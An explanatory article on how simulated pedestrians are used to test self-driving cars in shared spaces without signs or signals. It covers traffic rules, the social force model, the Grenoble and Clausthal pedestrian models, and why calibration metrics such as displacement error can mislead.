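# Simulated pedestrians and cyclists as a test for self-driving cars in shared spaces without signs or signals

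## Shared spaces, and how a simulated pedestrian tests a car

A shared space is a street or square where planners have removed or reduced the kerbs, road markings, signs and signals, so that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers settle who goes first by watching one another. Self-driving cars and shuttles, or automated vehicles (AVs), are beginning to encounter people under similar conditions. Because testing dangerous encounters with real people could injure them, developers run the vehicle's driving software through a simulated street filled with computer-generated pedestrians and cyclists. A pedestrian model, which is a set of rules or a learned function, controls how each simulated person moves. If the simulated people walk, wait and hesitate differently from real people, the vehicle can pass the test and still fail in a real shared space. Engineers call this difference between simulation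 and reality the sim-to-real gap.

The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman (1945–2008) pioneered shared space in the province of Friesland. He held that drivers who cannot tell who has priority slow down and look at the people around them, and that signs make that care seem unnecessary. At one junction in the Frisian town of Drachten, recorded accidents fell from 36 in the four years before the traffic lights were removed to two in the two years after, though these are small numbers from a single site. In Ashford, in the English county of Kent, the transport researchers Moody and Melia found that where traffic was heavy, pedestrians gave way to cars more often than cars gave way to them. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found that adults mingled with the traffic below about 90 vehicles an hour, but treated the same surface as an ordinary road at 110. A pedestrian model fitted to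 light traffic may therefore be wrong when traffic is heavier. In 2018 the British government told local authorities to halt new shared-space schemes, after organisations of blind people had objected to them for years.

### No signs seldom means no law

New South Wales' *Road Rules 2014* (2014) treat two places that can look almost identical very differently. In a town square with no signs, the default speed limit for built-up areas, 50 km/h, applies. Where two roads meet there, a driver going straight ahead must give way to vehicles from the right. A turning driver must also give way to pedestrians crossing the road the car is entering, but the intersection rule does not require this of a driver going straight ahead.

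A "shared zone" sign at the entrance sets the speed limit at the number shown and requires drivers to give way to any pedestrian in the zone, slowing down and, if necessary, stopping to avoid a collision. Cessnock City Council, north of Sydney, says the maximum in a shared zone is always 10 km/h and notes that there may be no lines, kerb or gutter. City of Wollongong lists the same limit. A car 20 m away takes 7.2 seconds to arrive at 10 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so a person can stroll across in front of the slower car but must run in front of the faster one. Because the sign stands at the edge of the zone, an AV in the middle must have detected it on the way in or have it recorded on a map.

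Pedestrians have duties too. NRMA's *Must pedestrians obey road rules?* reprints the rule that they must not "unreasonably obstruct the path of any driver". The law leaves open what counts as "unreasonably", so a programmer who turns it into a number of seconds has to make that judgement.

Other countries have different priority rules. British drivers should give way to pedestrians who have already started to cross at a junction or side road, according to the Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*. Swiss law requires that someone have right of way everywhere, and in the Swiss version of the shared street, pedestrians have it. Anyone designing a simulated test needs to state which priority rules it assumes, because a manoeuvre that is lawful under one set can be an offence under another.

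### Why these places are hard for an automated vehicle

On an ordinary road, lanes, lights and crossings settle in advance much of what road users would otherwise have to negotiate. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2023) calls places "unstructured" when they have no clear lane marks or road dividers and people there follow no strict traffic rules. In such places, driving software cannot use a red light to predict that a pedestrian will wait. Ordinary city streets pose a milder form of the problem. In September 2026, Uber and the British start-up Wayve were testing autonomous cars in London among buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians, according to *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026).

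The direction pedestrians come from adds to the difficulty. At a zebra crossing, people cross the car's path at roughly a right angle, but in a square they come from anywhere, including from behind and diagonally ahead. Most research on pedestrians and AVs has looked only at perpendicular crossings. To address this gap, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had participants meet automated shuttles at 45, 90 and 135 degrees in a virtual reality copy of shopping streets in Delft. Knowing where people looked helped predict where they would walk, but how much it helped depended on the angle. Good results on right-angle crossings therefore don't establish that a model works on diagonal ones.

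Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied about 5.6 hours of video from a small, human-driven electric car as it moved at roughly 2 m/s through two pedestrian areas and an underground car park at and near the University of Sydney. They counted 304 interactions. In 36% of them pedestrians changed their path, in 13% people standing nearby made way, in 7% people stopped to let the car pass, and in 8% somebody warned a companion who had not noticed it. The researchers counted only encounters in which someone reacted to the car, so these percentages leave out people who ignored it.

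Still, the car got through partly because people stepped aside, and its driver stopped only when someone blocked the way. An AV that stops whenever a person might enter its path may never move in a busy square, because there is nearly always someone who might, and once people learn that it stops for everyone, they have little reason to wait for it. A developer who lets it creep forward instead is relying on people to make way, and needs to know how often they won't.

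### One step of a simulation

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built CARLA, an open-source simulator for training and testing urban driving software (*CARLA*, 2017). It has since reached version 1.0, and developers can connect a complete self-driving system to its simulated streets, sensors, traffic and pedestrians.

Simulators of this kind divide time into short steps. A server program runs the simulated world, and the developer writes a client program that sends it instructions. CARLA's *Foundations* describes a synchronous mode, in which the server waits for a "tick" from the client before it advances the clock, for example by 0.05 seconds.

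A simulated woman and an AV are on converging paths. At the start of each time step, the pedestrian model receives whatever the modeller has decided she can perceive. This is often the exact position and speed of everyone nearby, though a careful modeller leaves out what is behind her or hidden by a parked van. The model uses this information to calculate what she does next, which may be a small change of speed and direction or a choice between crossing and waiting. She then moves, covering about 7 cm per time step at a normal walking pace.

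The AV's software gets its own observation, such as camera images and a speed reading, and returns three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The server calculates the vehicle's new position, the clock advances, and the next step begins with each party observing what the other has just done. A ten-second encounter takes 200 steps.

In the simulator's default mode, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the driving software. Slow software may then brake for a pedestrian who has already moved on, so the result depends partly on the speed of the computer.

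The pedestrians in the original version of CARLA were simple. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave each town a map that steered pedestrians towards pavements and marked crossings but still allowed them to cross anywhere. Pedestrians wandered about, avoiding one another and trying to avoid cars. If a car hit one, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and put a new one somewhere else. This works well enough for an ordinary street. In a square with no pavement or crossing, most of what the map encodes is missing, and a simulator needs a separate model of how road users negotiate with one another instead.

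### Training, tuning, searching for failures and estimating risk

Developers run this loop for four purposes, and a pedestrian model can be good enough for one of them and useless for another.

In training, the software learns to drive from the simulated encounters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one driving program by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Their reward rose with speed and distance covered towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and with straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Training ran for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving. Software trained like this adapts to how the simulated people around it behave. If pedestrians always jump out of the way, the software can learn to push through them because it receives no penalty for doing so.

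Tuning is more modest, because the developer only adjusts a few settings of a working controller, such as how hard it brakes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tuned the controller of their rule-based driver in one simulated town and then tested it in a second. This guards against settings that suit only one street layout, but not against settings that suit only one kind of pedestrian, because pedestrians followed the same rules in both towns.

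In a search for failures, the developer varies when simulated pedestrians step out, how fast they walk and what hides them, and looks for a collision. The developer doesn't need to know how common the behaviour is, because one collision is enough to reveal a fault if a real person could have behaved that way.

Estimating risk does require knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs. The expected number of collisions is the sum, over all kinds of encounter, of that frequency multiplied by the chance that the encounter ends in a collision. Suppose that one simulated pedestrian in 1,000 steps out without looking, but one in 100 does so in the real square. The estimate for that kind of encounter is then a tenth of the true value, even if the simulation reproduces how pedestrians move perfectly.

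### The social force model

Many pedestrian models for mixed traffic, where people on foot, cyclists and motor vehicles move in the same area, build on an equation that Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, wrote for crowds on foot. It treats a walker as if forces were acting on them and adds the forces up:

dw/dt = (v⁰e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(borders) + Σ f(attractions) + fluctuations

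The left side is the pedestrian's acceleration or, strictly, the rate of change of their preferred velocity w. Their actual velocity v equals w up to a maximum speed, which Helbing and Molnár set at 1.3 times the speed at which the person would like to walk.

The first term on the right is the pull towards the goal, where v⁰ is the desired speed, e is an arrow of length one pointing towards the next stretch of the route, and τ is the relaxation time, which sets how quickly people return to their desired speed after a disturbance. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 seconds. Someone standing still therefore starts off with an acceleration of 1.34/0.5, or about 2.7 m/s², and the pull falls to zero as they reach their desired speed. A smaller τ makes walkers more aggressive.

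The second term pushes the pedestrian away from every other person. The push falls off exponentially with distance. With the published values, a stranger standing 30 cm away produces a push of about 2.6 m/s², and one standing a metre away produces 0.25 m/s². If the stranger is walking, the zone of discomfort is an ellipse stretched along their direction of travel, because people leave room for one another's next steps. The model halves the effect of anything outside the pedestrian's 200-degree field of view.

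Walls and other borders push people away in the same way, very strongly at 20 cm and weakly at a metre. Attractions pull people towards friends or shop windows, usually less strongly as their interest fades. Fluctuations are random variations in behaviour, such as which side someone chooses to pass an obstacle when both are equally good. Helbing and Molnár left attractions and fluctuations out of their own simulations.

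Each of these terms represents a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not a physical force. Adding them together is an assumption about how people combine motives.

Helbing and Molnár chose parameter values compatible with measurements. This is a form of calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches recorded behaviour. Validation means checking the model against evidence that nobody used to build it. Their model could be checked against crowd patterns they had not programmed in. Simulated walkers in a corridor formed lanes, and two groups at a narrow door took turns to pass, as real crowds do. These results are good evidence about crowds but no evidence about how one person behaves in front of one car, because the original equation does not include cars.

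Later researchers added vehicles as a further source of repulsion, which requires modellers to choose how strong the repulsion is, how far it reaches and how it grows with speed. A more serious problem is that the forces can cancel out and leave a simulated person hesitating in the vehicle's path, where a real person would decide to go or wait. Helbing and Molnár reserved their equation for familiar situations in which people react almost automatically, and proposed models of decision-making for complex or new ones. Meeting a driverless shuttle in an unmarked square seems closer to a complex or new situation. Golchoubian and colleagues describe several models that add game theory for this reason, with a table of payoffs for a few actions by the pedestrian and the car. Other models learn movement from recorded paths instead of following hand-written rules.

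### Replayed encounters, reacting encounters and their measures

In an open-loop test, one party replays a recorded path whatever the other does. CARLA can store a whole simulation and play it back this way. If the AV brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded pedestrian crossing in front of it still walks exactly as before and may walk into the side of the stopped vehicle. In a closed-loop test, each party reacts to the other. Negotiation can happen only in a closed loop, but an open loop makes comparison with recorded behaviour much easier.

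The usual measure for that comparison is average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the simulated and recorded positions, averaged over all moments. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last moment only. Li and colleagues found that adding gaze and information about the situation to their model cut FDE by 8.47%.

Researchers measure safety in seconds rather than metres. Time to arrival (TTA) is the time until an approaching vehicle reaches the point where the pedestrian will cross. A pedestrian's decision to cross before the vehicle gets there is called gap acceptance. Time to conflict, often called time to collision, is the time until the two would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. It is undefined when they are not on course to meet. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross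 and the other reaching it, so it measures how narrowly they missed.

In an invented example, a woman walks across a square at 1 m/s while a shuttle approaches at a right angle at 4 m/s. Their paths cross 3 m ahead of her and 20 m ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle's TTA is 20/4, or 5 seconds. She passes the crossing point after 3 seconds and the shuttle arrives after 5, so PET is 2 seconds. Time to conflict is undefined because they don't reach that point together. If the shuttle had started 12 m from it, both would have arrived after 3 seconds, which would have been the time to conflict.

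Two pedestrian models can then simulate her while the shuttle replays its recorded path. She hesitates for a second under model A and hurries under model B.

| | Recorded | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked after 1 s | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| After 2 s | 2 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| After 3 s | 3 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| After 4 s | 4 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| ADE | – | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| FDE | – | 1 m | 1 m |
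| Passes the crossing point after | 3 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| PET | 2 s | 1 s | 3 s |

Each model is wrong by 0, 1, 1 and 1 m, so both have an ADE of 0.75 m and an FDE of 1 m. But Model A halves the real margin and Model B increases it by half, so a developer who looked only at ADE and FDE could not tell which model makes the shuttle look safer than it is. The margin calculation also treats the pedestrian and the shuttle as points. If the shuttle is 2 m wide, she needs another second at 1 m/s to clear its path, and in Model A she clears it just as the shuttle arrives.

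The results change again in a closed-loop test, where the shuttle can react to the pedestrian. Suppose the shuttle brakes when the woman in Model A hesitates, and reaches the crossing point after 7 seconds instead of 5. PET rises to 3 seconds, more than in the recording, so her hesitation no longer shows up as a narrow miss. ADE does not help much either, because the shuttle in the recording did not brake.

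## The Grenoble model: pedestrians around an automated vehicle, checked against recorded paths

The social force model calculates a pedestrian's movement as a sum of forces, so it does not represent choices such as hesitating or hurrying. *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* (Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps that model for most of a pedestrian's walk and adds rules that take over when a vehicle is about to come too close. The researchers work at Université Grenoble Alpes and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They compared their simulated pedestrians with real people recorded by drones and car sensors on campuses in the United States, China and France. Because they published the decision rules and their settings, anyone can work out by hand what a simulated person will do in front of a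 given car.

The Grenoble researchers built the model mainly so that an AV could predict where the people around it will be a few seconds later. They also proposed testing AV software against the simulated crowd. Testing is harder than prediction because the crowd has to respond realistically to anything the software might do, not only to the way the car drives now.

### What forces get wrong

Before writing any rules, Prédhumeau and colleagues watched drone videos of people around cars and collected published observations, including some of an automated shuttle. When a vehicle came from ahead or behind, people slowed down and swerved to pass alongside it. When it came from the side, they stayed on their path and changed speed. Some ran across, some slowed or stopped, and some hesitated and stepped back.

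A force model can reproduce the swerve but works less well when a car comes from the side. A car on the left pushes a simulated pedestrian to the right, so she curves away where a real person would have kept straight. She can stand still only where the pull towards her goal and the push from the car cancel out, and that point moves with the car, so she slides about instead of waiting. She also cannot run, because the model caps her speed. In a group, the force that keeps friends together can cancel the push from the car, so that a simulated pedestrian follows the others and collides with the car.

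Reshaping the force that the car exerts on pedestrians helps only to a limited extent. In *Agent-based Microscopic Pedestrian Interaction with Intelligent Vehicles in Shared Space* (2017), Yang, Kurt and colleagues at Ohio State University surrounded the vehicle with an ellipse that extends further ahead the faster the vehicle drives. The push on a pedestrian is k₁exp(−k₂b), where b is half the width of the ellipse that passes through her position, so it weakens as she gets further from the vehicle's path. A later version from the same laboratory gave the front, middle and rear of the car different pushes, and the Grenoble model borrows that force for vehicles that pose no immediate threat. But the same set of strengths applied to every direction of approach. Compared with recorded paths, the simulated people turned too little for a car from ahead or behind and too much for one from the side.

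In 2015, Anvari, Bell and colleagues combined a force model with a separate layer of rules for detecting and resolving conflicts, in one of the first models of pedestrians and cars in a shared space. Prédhumeau and colleagues, a rival team, object that its pedestrians always slow down and swerve when on a collision course with a car, and that none walk in groups. If they are right, an AV tested among these pedestrians would never meet one who runs to cross in front of it.

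### From a quadratic equation to a decision

In the Grenoble model, a simulated woman notices a vehicle within 10 m if it is inside her 220-degree field of view, and within 3.3 m in any direction because she can hear it. The model then draws three circles around the vehicle's centre. With the settings that the researchers finally chose, and a golf cart as the vehicle, the circles have these radii:

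| Zone | Radius | Effect on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1.45 m | The two bodies touch |
| Danger | 1.90 m | She must make a decision if she is about to enter |
| Risk | 2.85 m | She keeps to a decision she has already made |

The danger zone stands for the distance that people insist on keeping from a vehicle, and the risk zone for the distance at which they feel comfortable.

To find out whether she is about to enter the danger zone, the model extends both paths in straight lines. Let p be her position relative to the vehicle, v her velocity relative to it and R the radius of the zone. She reaches the edge of the zone at the time t when |p + vt| = R. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation:

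(v·v)t² + 2(p·v)t + (p·p − R²) = 0

If the equation has no real solution, the pedestrian will never enter the danger zone, and the forces alone keep steering her. If it has two, she enters at the earlier time and leaves at the later one. The earlier time is her time to conflict, measured to the danger zone instead of the vehicle. The rules apply if this time is between −1 and 5 seconds. A negative value means she is already inside the zone.

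The calculation uses the pedestrian's preferred walking speed, even if she has slowed down. Otherwise, a pedestrian who had stopped for a car would find that she was no longer in danger, start walking, find that she was in danger again, and stop. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle will keep its current speed and direction, so she detects braking only from the vehicle's slightly lower speed at the next time step.

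The type of encounter depends on the interaction angle, which is the angle between the pedestrian's and the vehicle's directions of travel. If the vehicle approaches within 25 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, the pedestrian turns sharply out of its path. Any other angle counts as an encounter from the side, and she needs to know who will reach the point where their paths cross first.

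To predict whether the pedestrian or the car will arrive first, the model uses the bearing angle, which is the angle between her walking direction and the direction from her to the nearest point of the car. If the angle grows, the car is shifting towards her side and she will arrive first. If it shrinks, the car is moving across in front of her and will arrive first. If it hardly changes, they will arrive together. The model treats any change of less than 0.1 radians per second, or about 6 degrees per second, as too small to show who will arrive first.

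Her decision follows from the answer:

- If she will clearly be first, she runs, at two to three times her preferred walking speed.
- If she will clearly be second, she decides to stop, and brakes once the conflict is less than two seconds away.
- If the order is unclear and she has not yet decided anything, she picks running or stopping at random.
- If the order becomes unclear after she has started to run, she keeps running. If she had decided to stop, she steps back.

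The model carries out a pedestrian's decision by changing the forces on her. If she decides to run, it replaces the pull towards her goal with a pull forwards at running speed, and if she decides to stop, it applies a force against her motion. It also removes the forces from other people, except those from physical contact, on the assumption that avoiding a vehicle on a collision course matters more than keeping personal space.

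### One cart, three starting positions

In a hypothetical encounter, the woman walks at 1 m/s and a golf cart 2.2 m long and 1.2 m wide comes from her left at 4 m/s. Their paths cross at a right angle, 3 m ahead of her and 8 m ahead of the cart's centre. The equation becomes 17t² − 70t + 69.4 = 0, with solutions at 1.66 and 2.46 seconds, so she would enter the danger zone in 1.66 seconds.

The nearest corner of the cart is 71 degrees to the left of her walking direction and, if both carry on, will be at 64 degrees a second later. The bearing is shrinking by 0.115 radians per second, just past the threshold, so the cart will clearly pass first and she decides to stop. Because the conflict is less than two seconds away, she brakes at once. With Helbing and Molnár's relaxation time of 0.5 seconds, she stops after about half a metre, 1.9 m from the side of the passing cart. She waits until the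 cart's centre is about 1.4 m past her, which puts her outside the risk zone, and then walks on.

Moving her closer to the crossing point changes the decision:

| Her distance from the crossing point | Enters the danger zone after | Change in bearing per second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.66 s | −0.115 rad | Stops |
| 2 m | 1.54 s | +0.063 rad | Runs or stops at random |
| 1.5 m | 1.53 s | +0.164 rad | Runs |

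If she kept walking from 1.5 m away, the cart would hit her. Running at 2 m/s, she gets across with about half a metre to spare. From 2 m away, the same woman in front of the same cart may run in one simulation and stop in the next.

### People in groups

Friends, couples, families and colleagues make up much of the crowd in a shopping street, and they usually avoid a car together. The model reproduces this by calculating the interaction angle and crossing order from the group's centre, average direction and average speed, so every member makes the same decision. When the order is unclear, the members copy whoever decides first.

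The exception is a member who is less than two seconds from an actual collision. That person makes the calculation from their own position, ignores the forces that hold the group together, and may leave the others for a moment. Prédhumeau and colleagues checked group behaviour only by watching the simulation. They have no measurements of how real groups divide around a car, and they expect tourists following a guide to behave differently from the groups they modelled.

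### Fitting the model to a car park in Ohio

The researchers calibrated the model with the CITR recordings, which an Ohio State team had made by drone in a university car park. In 16 staged encounters, eight people walked while someone drove a golf cart past or among them. The cart came from ahead in four encounters, from behind in four and from one side in four. In the other four, two groups of four people walked towards each other and the cart drove between the groups.

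Prédhumeau and colleagues searched for the best values of five settings: the width of the danger margin, the width of the risk margin, the angle that distinguishes side encounters from others, the range of times to conflict that calls for a decision, and the time at which a conflict counts as imminent. Trying a few values of each gave 486 combinations. They ran each combination five times on all 16 encounters, for a total of 38,880 simulations, and measured how far the simulated people strayed from the recorded ones.

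They set four randomly chosen encounters aside for validation and divided the other 12 into three blocks of four. They tested each block in turn with settings chosen on the other two, looking for the lowest ADE. They also rejected combinations of settings that led to a collision, because nobody had been hit in the recordings.

The search tried danger margins of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7 m, and each of the three rounds produced a different one. The limit for when a conflict becomes imminent also differed between rounds, at three, two and one seconds. These settings govern how close a simulated person lets a car come and how late she brakes, yet a different choice of eight encounters was enough to move them from one end of the range to the other. The researchers took the set with the lowest test error, which had a margin of 0.45 m and a limit of two seconds.

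That set gave an ADE of 1.39 m on the four held-back encounters, close to its test error of 1.25 m. The 1.39 m error is about the distance a person walks in one second, and three times the danger margin. The validation is real but narrow, because the held-back encounters took place in the same car park, with the same sort of cart and the same four arrangements. The simulation also received each person's real starting point and destination, whereas an AV in a square would have to guess the destination.

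### Better than forces at keeping a distance

The researchers then ran the four held-back encounters 20 times each, with the full model and with forces alone, and compared the results over the first five seconds. The two versions did not differ significantly in where people ended up, how fast they were moving or which way they faced. The decision rules seemed to help a little when the cart came from the side and hurt a little when it came from ahead or behind, but these differences were small enough to be chance.

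The rules did help the model predict how close each person came to the cart. They significantly reduced its error in three of the four encounters, all except the one in which the cart came from behind. They also reduced collisions, from 2.19% of simulated people with forces alone to 0.16%. Each encounter had eight people and was run 20 times, so collisions fell from 14 to one among 640 simulated people.

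This is the best evidence for the decision rules, but it comes from only 32 real people, and repeating each simulation 20 times does not increase that number.

### Dalian and Nantes

The Dalian recordings, or DUT, were filmed by drone on a crowded campus at Dalian University of Technology in China, and show people and cars going about their day. Of the three sets, they are the closest to a real shared space. Prédhumeau and colleagues simulated a stream of 28 pedestrians crossing in front of a car, with and without groups, and looked for six behaviours seen in the videos. A model with forces alone produced three of them: speeding up, slowing down, and hesitating and stepping back. The full model also produced running, stopping without sliding, and groups that stayed together without hitting the car. Its pedestrians kept to straight lines, as the real ones had.

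But the researchers had watched these same videos when they decided which behaviours to build in. The result therefore confirms that the rules work as intended, but does not validate the model. It also does not compare how often people in Dalian and simulated pedestrians ran or stopped.

A stricter test used recordings from a car park at the École Centrale de Nantes, an engineering school in western France. A Renault Fluence used its own cameras and laser scanner to record 19 staged encounters, each with five to 11 pedestrians. The researchers started each simulation at a moment when the car had detected somebody within 10 m, and left the settings from Ohio unchanged.

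| Average error | Ohio, four held-back encounters | Nantes, 19 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Position over the first five seconds (ADE) | 0.89 m | 1.21 m |
| Speed | 0.43 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Direction | 12° | 31° |
| Closest distance to the vehicle | 0.71 m | 1.93 m |

Prédhumeau and colleagues describe the model as reliable in a new setting, though less accurate there. That is fair for position and speed but generous for the closest distance, where the error is nearly three times as large as in Ohio and larger than the radius of the danger zone. They suggest that a full-sized car may make people keep further away than a golf cart does, and that people in France may keep a different distance from vehicles than people in the United States, a question the Clausthal model raises more directly. The car's sensors also missed some pedestrians, and the simulation left out parked cars that had stood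 in people's way.

The published error is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether the simulated people came too close to the Renault or stayed too far away. The direction matters because people who stay too far away make a vehicle look safer than it is, while people who come too close may lead a developer to make it overly cautious.

### Why a low displacement error proves little about reactions

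ADE was about a third higher for Nantes than for Ohio, while the error in closest distance was nearly three times as high. A developer who looked only at ADE would conclude that the model had transferred well to Nantes.

Part of the reason is that ADE depends on many things besides how people react to a car. The researchers did not know each real person's preferred walking speed, so they gave each simulated person a random one, with an average of 1.34 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s. Someone who walks 0.26 m/s faster than their simulated counterpart is 1.3 m ahead after five seconds. That difference alone produces an ADE of 0.65 m over those five seconds, even if both react to the cart in the same way. Prédhumeau and colleagues found that the speed error hardly grew with time in three of the four encounters, and concluded that most of it came from these starting values.

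A simulated pedestrian can also have a lower ADE despite reacting less realistically. Suppose that a real man stops 2 m short of a car's path and lets it go by. One simulated man walks into the path and is hit, ending up 2 m from the real one. Another runs across safely and stands 2 m beyond the path, 4 m from the real one. The man who was hit has the smaller error, although people do run across and don't walk into the car. Prédhumeau and colleagues give a similar example and recommend comparing behaviour, such as the distance people keep from the vehicle, as well as paths, but they used ADE to choose their settings.

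A recording shows only one thing a person might have done. In the invented encounter, the woman who starts 2 m from the crossing point runs in about half of the simulations and stops in the rest. If a recording showed a real woman stopping in that situation, about half of the simulations would count as errors, even if half of real people would have run. Testing the model properly would require observing many people in the same situation and comparing the proportions who run and stop with those in the simulations.

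### The cart never reacted

In all the comparisons with measured paths, the simulated vehicle replayed its recorded path, so these were open-loop tests. Prédhumeau and colleagues had good reasons for this. If the vehicle and the pedestrians adapt to each other at once, nobody can tell whether a pedestrian ran because of her own plans or because the car had just sped up. The recorded vehicles had also driven very straight, so there was little evidence of how people respond to one that brakes or swerves. Yang, Johora and colleagues (2021) fitted Ohio State's newer model to CITR, DUT and a third set of recordings in *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence*. Their model has the same limit, because during calibration they moved one simulated person at a time while everyone else, including the vehicle, followed the recording.

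In the first Ohio State simulator, the car and the pedestrians did respond to each other. The car slowed for the nearest pedestrian in view and stopped if that pedestrian came closer still. But the researchers checked the simulator only by running it and seeing that the behaviour looked reasonable, with every pedestrian staying more than 2 m from the car. Neither team compared a complete simulated negotiation, in which both sides adapt, with a real one.

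The Grenoble pedestrians can respond to a car that adapts, because they make a new decision at every time step. But the rules then produce some behaviour that no recording has confirmed. Suppose the golf cart brakes at 2 m/s² for the woman who starts 3 m from the crossing point. After half a second it has slowed to 3 m/s, and her bearing to it is changing by only 0.083 radians per second. The model treats that rate as unclear, and a pedestrian who has decided to stop and then becomes unsure steps back, so she backs away from the cart even though it is giving way to her.

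Some real people might do the same, but others would take the braking as a signal to start walking. A developer who used this simulated crowd to decide how early a shuttle should brake would be relying on a reaction that the model's rules produce but nobody has observed.

### A crowd that keeps out of the way

Discarding the settings that led to collisions makes sense for a model that predicts paths, because real people seldom walk into slow vehicles. But it causes problems for anyone using the same model to estimate how often an AV will hit people, because the researchers chose the settings partly to keep collisions close to zero.

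The recordings are too few to establish the true collision rate. Sixteen encounters with eight people amount to 128 occasions on which a person could have been hit. Even if these were independent, 128 occasions without a collision would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 2.3%, so the recordings cannot rule out even the 2.19% that forces alone produced in the later comparison. Golf carts clearly hit far fewer people than that, but these recordings are not enough to show it. The participants were also students and academics who knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers point out that parents with children or elderly people out for a walk would behave differently.

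Yang and colleagues made the same choice in their 2021 model, calling the motion effective only if the simulated pedestrians avoided all collisions.

In the comparison with the Ohio recordings, the simulated cart followed its path regardless of anyone in front of it, and 639 of 640 simulated people still got out of its way. Driving software that ignored pedestrians could therefore finish a similar test with almost no collisions.

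*Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space* (2024) raises a related objection to ORCA, a widely used crowd model in which each walker does half the work of avoiding a collision. The objection is that distracted and uncooperative people don't do their half. The paper instead uses its own training environment, built from recordings of a shared space.

### SPACiSS: using the crowd to test navigation

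Prédhumeau and colleagues released their model as an open-source simulator, SPACiSS (Simulator for Pedestrians and an Autonomous Car in Shared Spaces). According to its documentation, *Simulation of Pedestrians and an Autonomous Car in Shared Spaces*, it includes a business district, a campus and a city centre, with eight ready-made scenarios for each. The simulator works with ROS, a set of software tools that many robotics laboratories use, so a developer can connect an existing navigation program. The program receives simulated sensor data and sends back driving commands. An ordinary computer can simulate 100 pedestrians in real time.

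If no outside program controls the car, the social force model can drive it. In that mode the car heads straight for its destination and steers away from walls but not from pedestrians.

A developer can make the crowd less cooperative by letting simulated people become visually distracted or stop at random, though both options are off by default. They are useful for finding failures but not for estimating risk, because the recordings don't show how often people in a shared space are distracted. The documentation also lists a child as a type of pedestrian but marks it "unused", so a developer who wants to include children has to model them first.

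Prédhumeau (2021) reported in a summary of her doctoral work, *Simulating Realistic Pedestrian Behaviors in the Context of Autonomous Vehicles*, that navigation programs were being tested in the simulated spaces. In *How To Evaluate the Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles Around Pedestrians?*, Kabtoul, Predhumeau and colleagues (2024) tested a navigation system in a shared-space crowd simulator that also runs under ROS. They proposed measures of safety, path quality and the comfort of people around the vehicle, and discussed what should count as a pass or a fail on each. This is better than counting collisions in a crowd that avoids nearly all of them, because a vehicle that forces people to run can fail on comfort even if it touches no one.

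They tested a "proactive" system, which tries to influence what pedestrians do. Spalanzani (2022), another of the Grenoble model's authors, described one such controller in a talk at a robotics workshop. It estimates how willing each pedestrian is to cooperate with the car, then chooses the speed that will get the most cooperation within safety limits. In simulation, this kept the car from freezing in dense crowds and shortened its journeys.

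A controller like this depends on how people respond when the car changes speed, which replaying recorded paths could not test in the Grenoble model. If simulated people give way too readily, the controller will seem to work better than it would in a real square.

Spalanzani described testing in simulation as fast, cheap and safe but "not entirely realistic", and presented an intermediate method from colleagues at Inria. They insert virtual objects into the laser-scanner data of a real car, so the test involves real sensors, brakes and ground without endangering anyone. This makes the vehicle's side of the test more realistic, but a virtual pedestrian would still need a model to determine whether she runs, stops or steps back.

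## The Clausthal model: does a simulator fitted in one place work in another?

When Prédhumeau and colleagues moved the Grenoble model from Ohio to Nantes without changing its settings, its error in how close people came to the car nearly tripled. Fatema Johora and Jörg Müller, of Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, studied this kind of move by fitting a simulator to recordings of a shared street in Hamburg and then running it on encounters filmed on the campus in Dalian. The average error in pedestrians' positions rose from 1.7 m to 5.6 m, and adjusting the model by hand brought it down only to 3.7 m.

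Johora and Müller built their simulator to help planners judge how safe and efficient a shared space will be, so it simulates cars as well as pedestrians. An AV developer would replace one of those cars with the vehicle under test.

### Routes, forces and a game

In *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces*, Johora and Müller (2018) divide their model into three layers. The route-planning layer draws straight lines between the corners of walls, trees and other obstacles wherever one corner is visible from another. A*, a standard search algorithm, then finds a short route along these lines to each road user's destination.

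The force layer handles encounters that need little thought. Pedestrians steer away from one another and from obstacles, as in Helbing and Molnár's equation. Cars follow the car ahead and brake for anyone who has already stepped out in front of them.

The game layer takes over when a car and a pedestrian are heading for the same place and each has a real choice. The pedestrian can continue across the car's path, slow down, or deviate by walking round behind the car. The car can only continue or slow down, because it can't sidestep.

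Johora and Müller use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and the followers choose their best reply. The car leads because it is faster.

To test the game's effect, they simulated one Hamburg scene with and without it. With forces alone, the cars swerved instead of stopping, and some pedestrians walked back and forth. With the game, two cars slowed to let people cross, as the real drivers had. But the simulated road users kept further apart than the real ones, which could make a vehicle under test look safer than it is.

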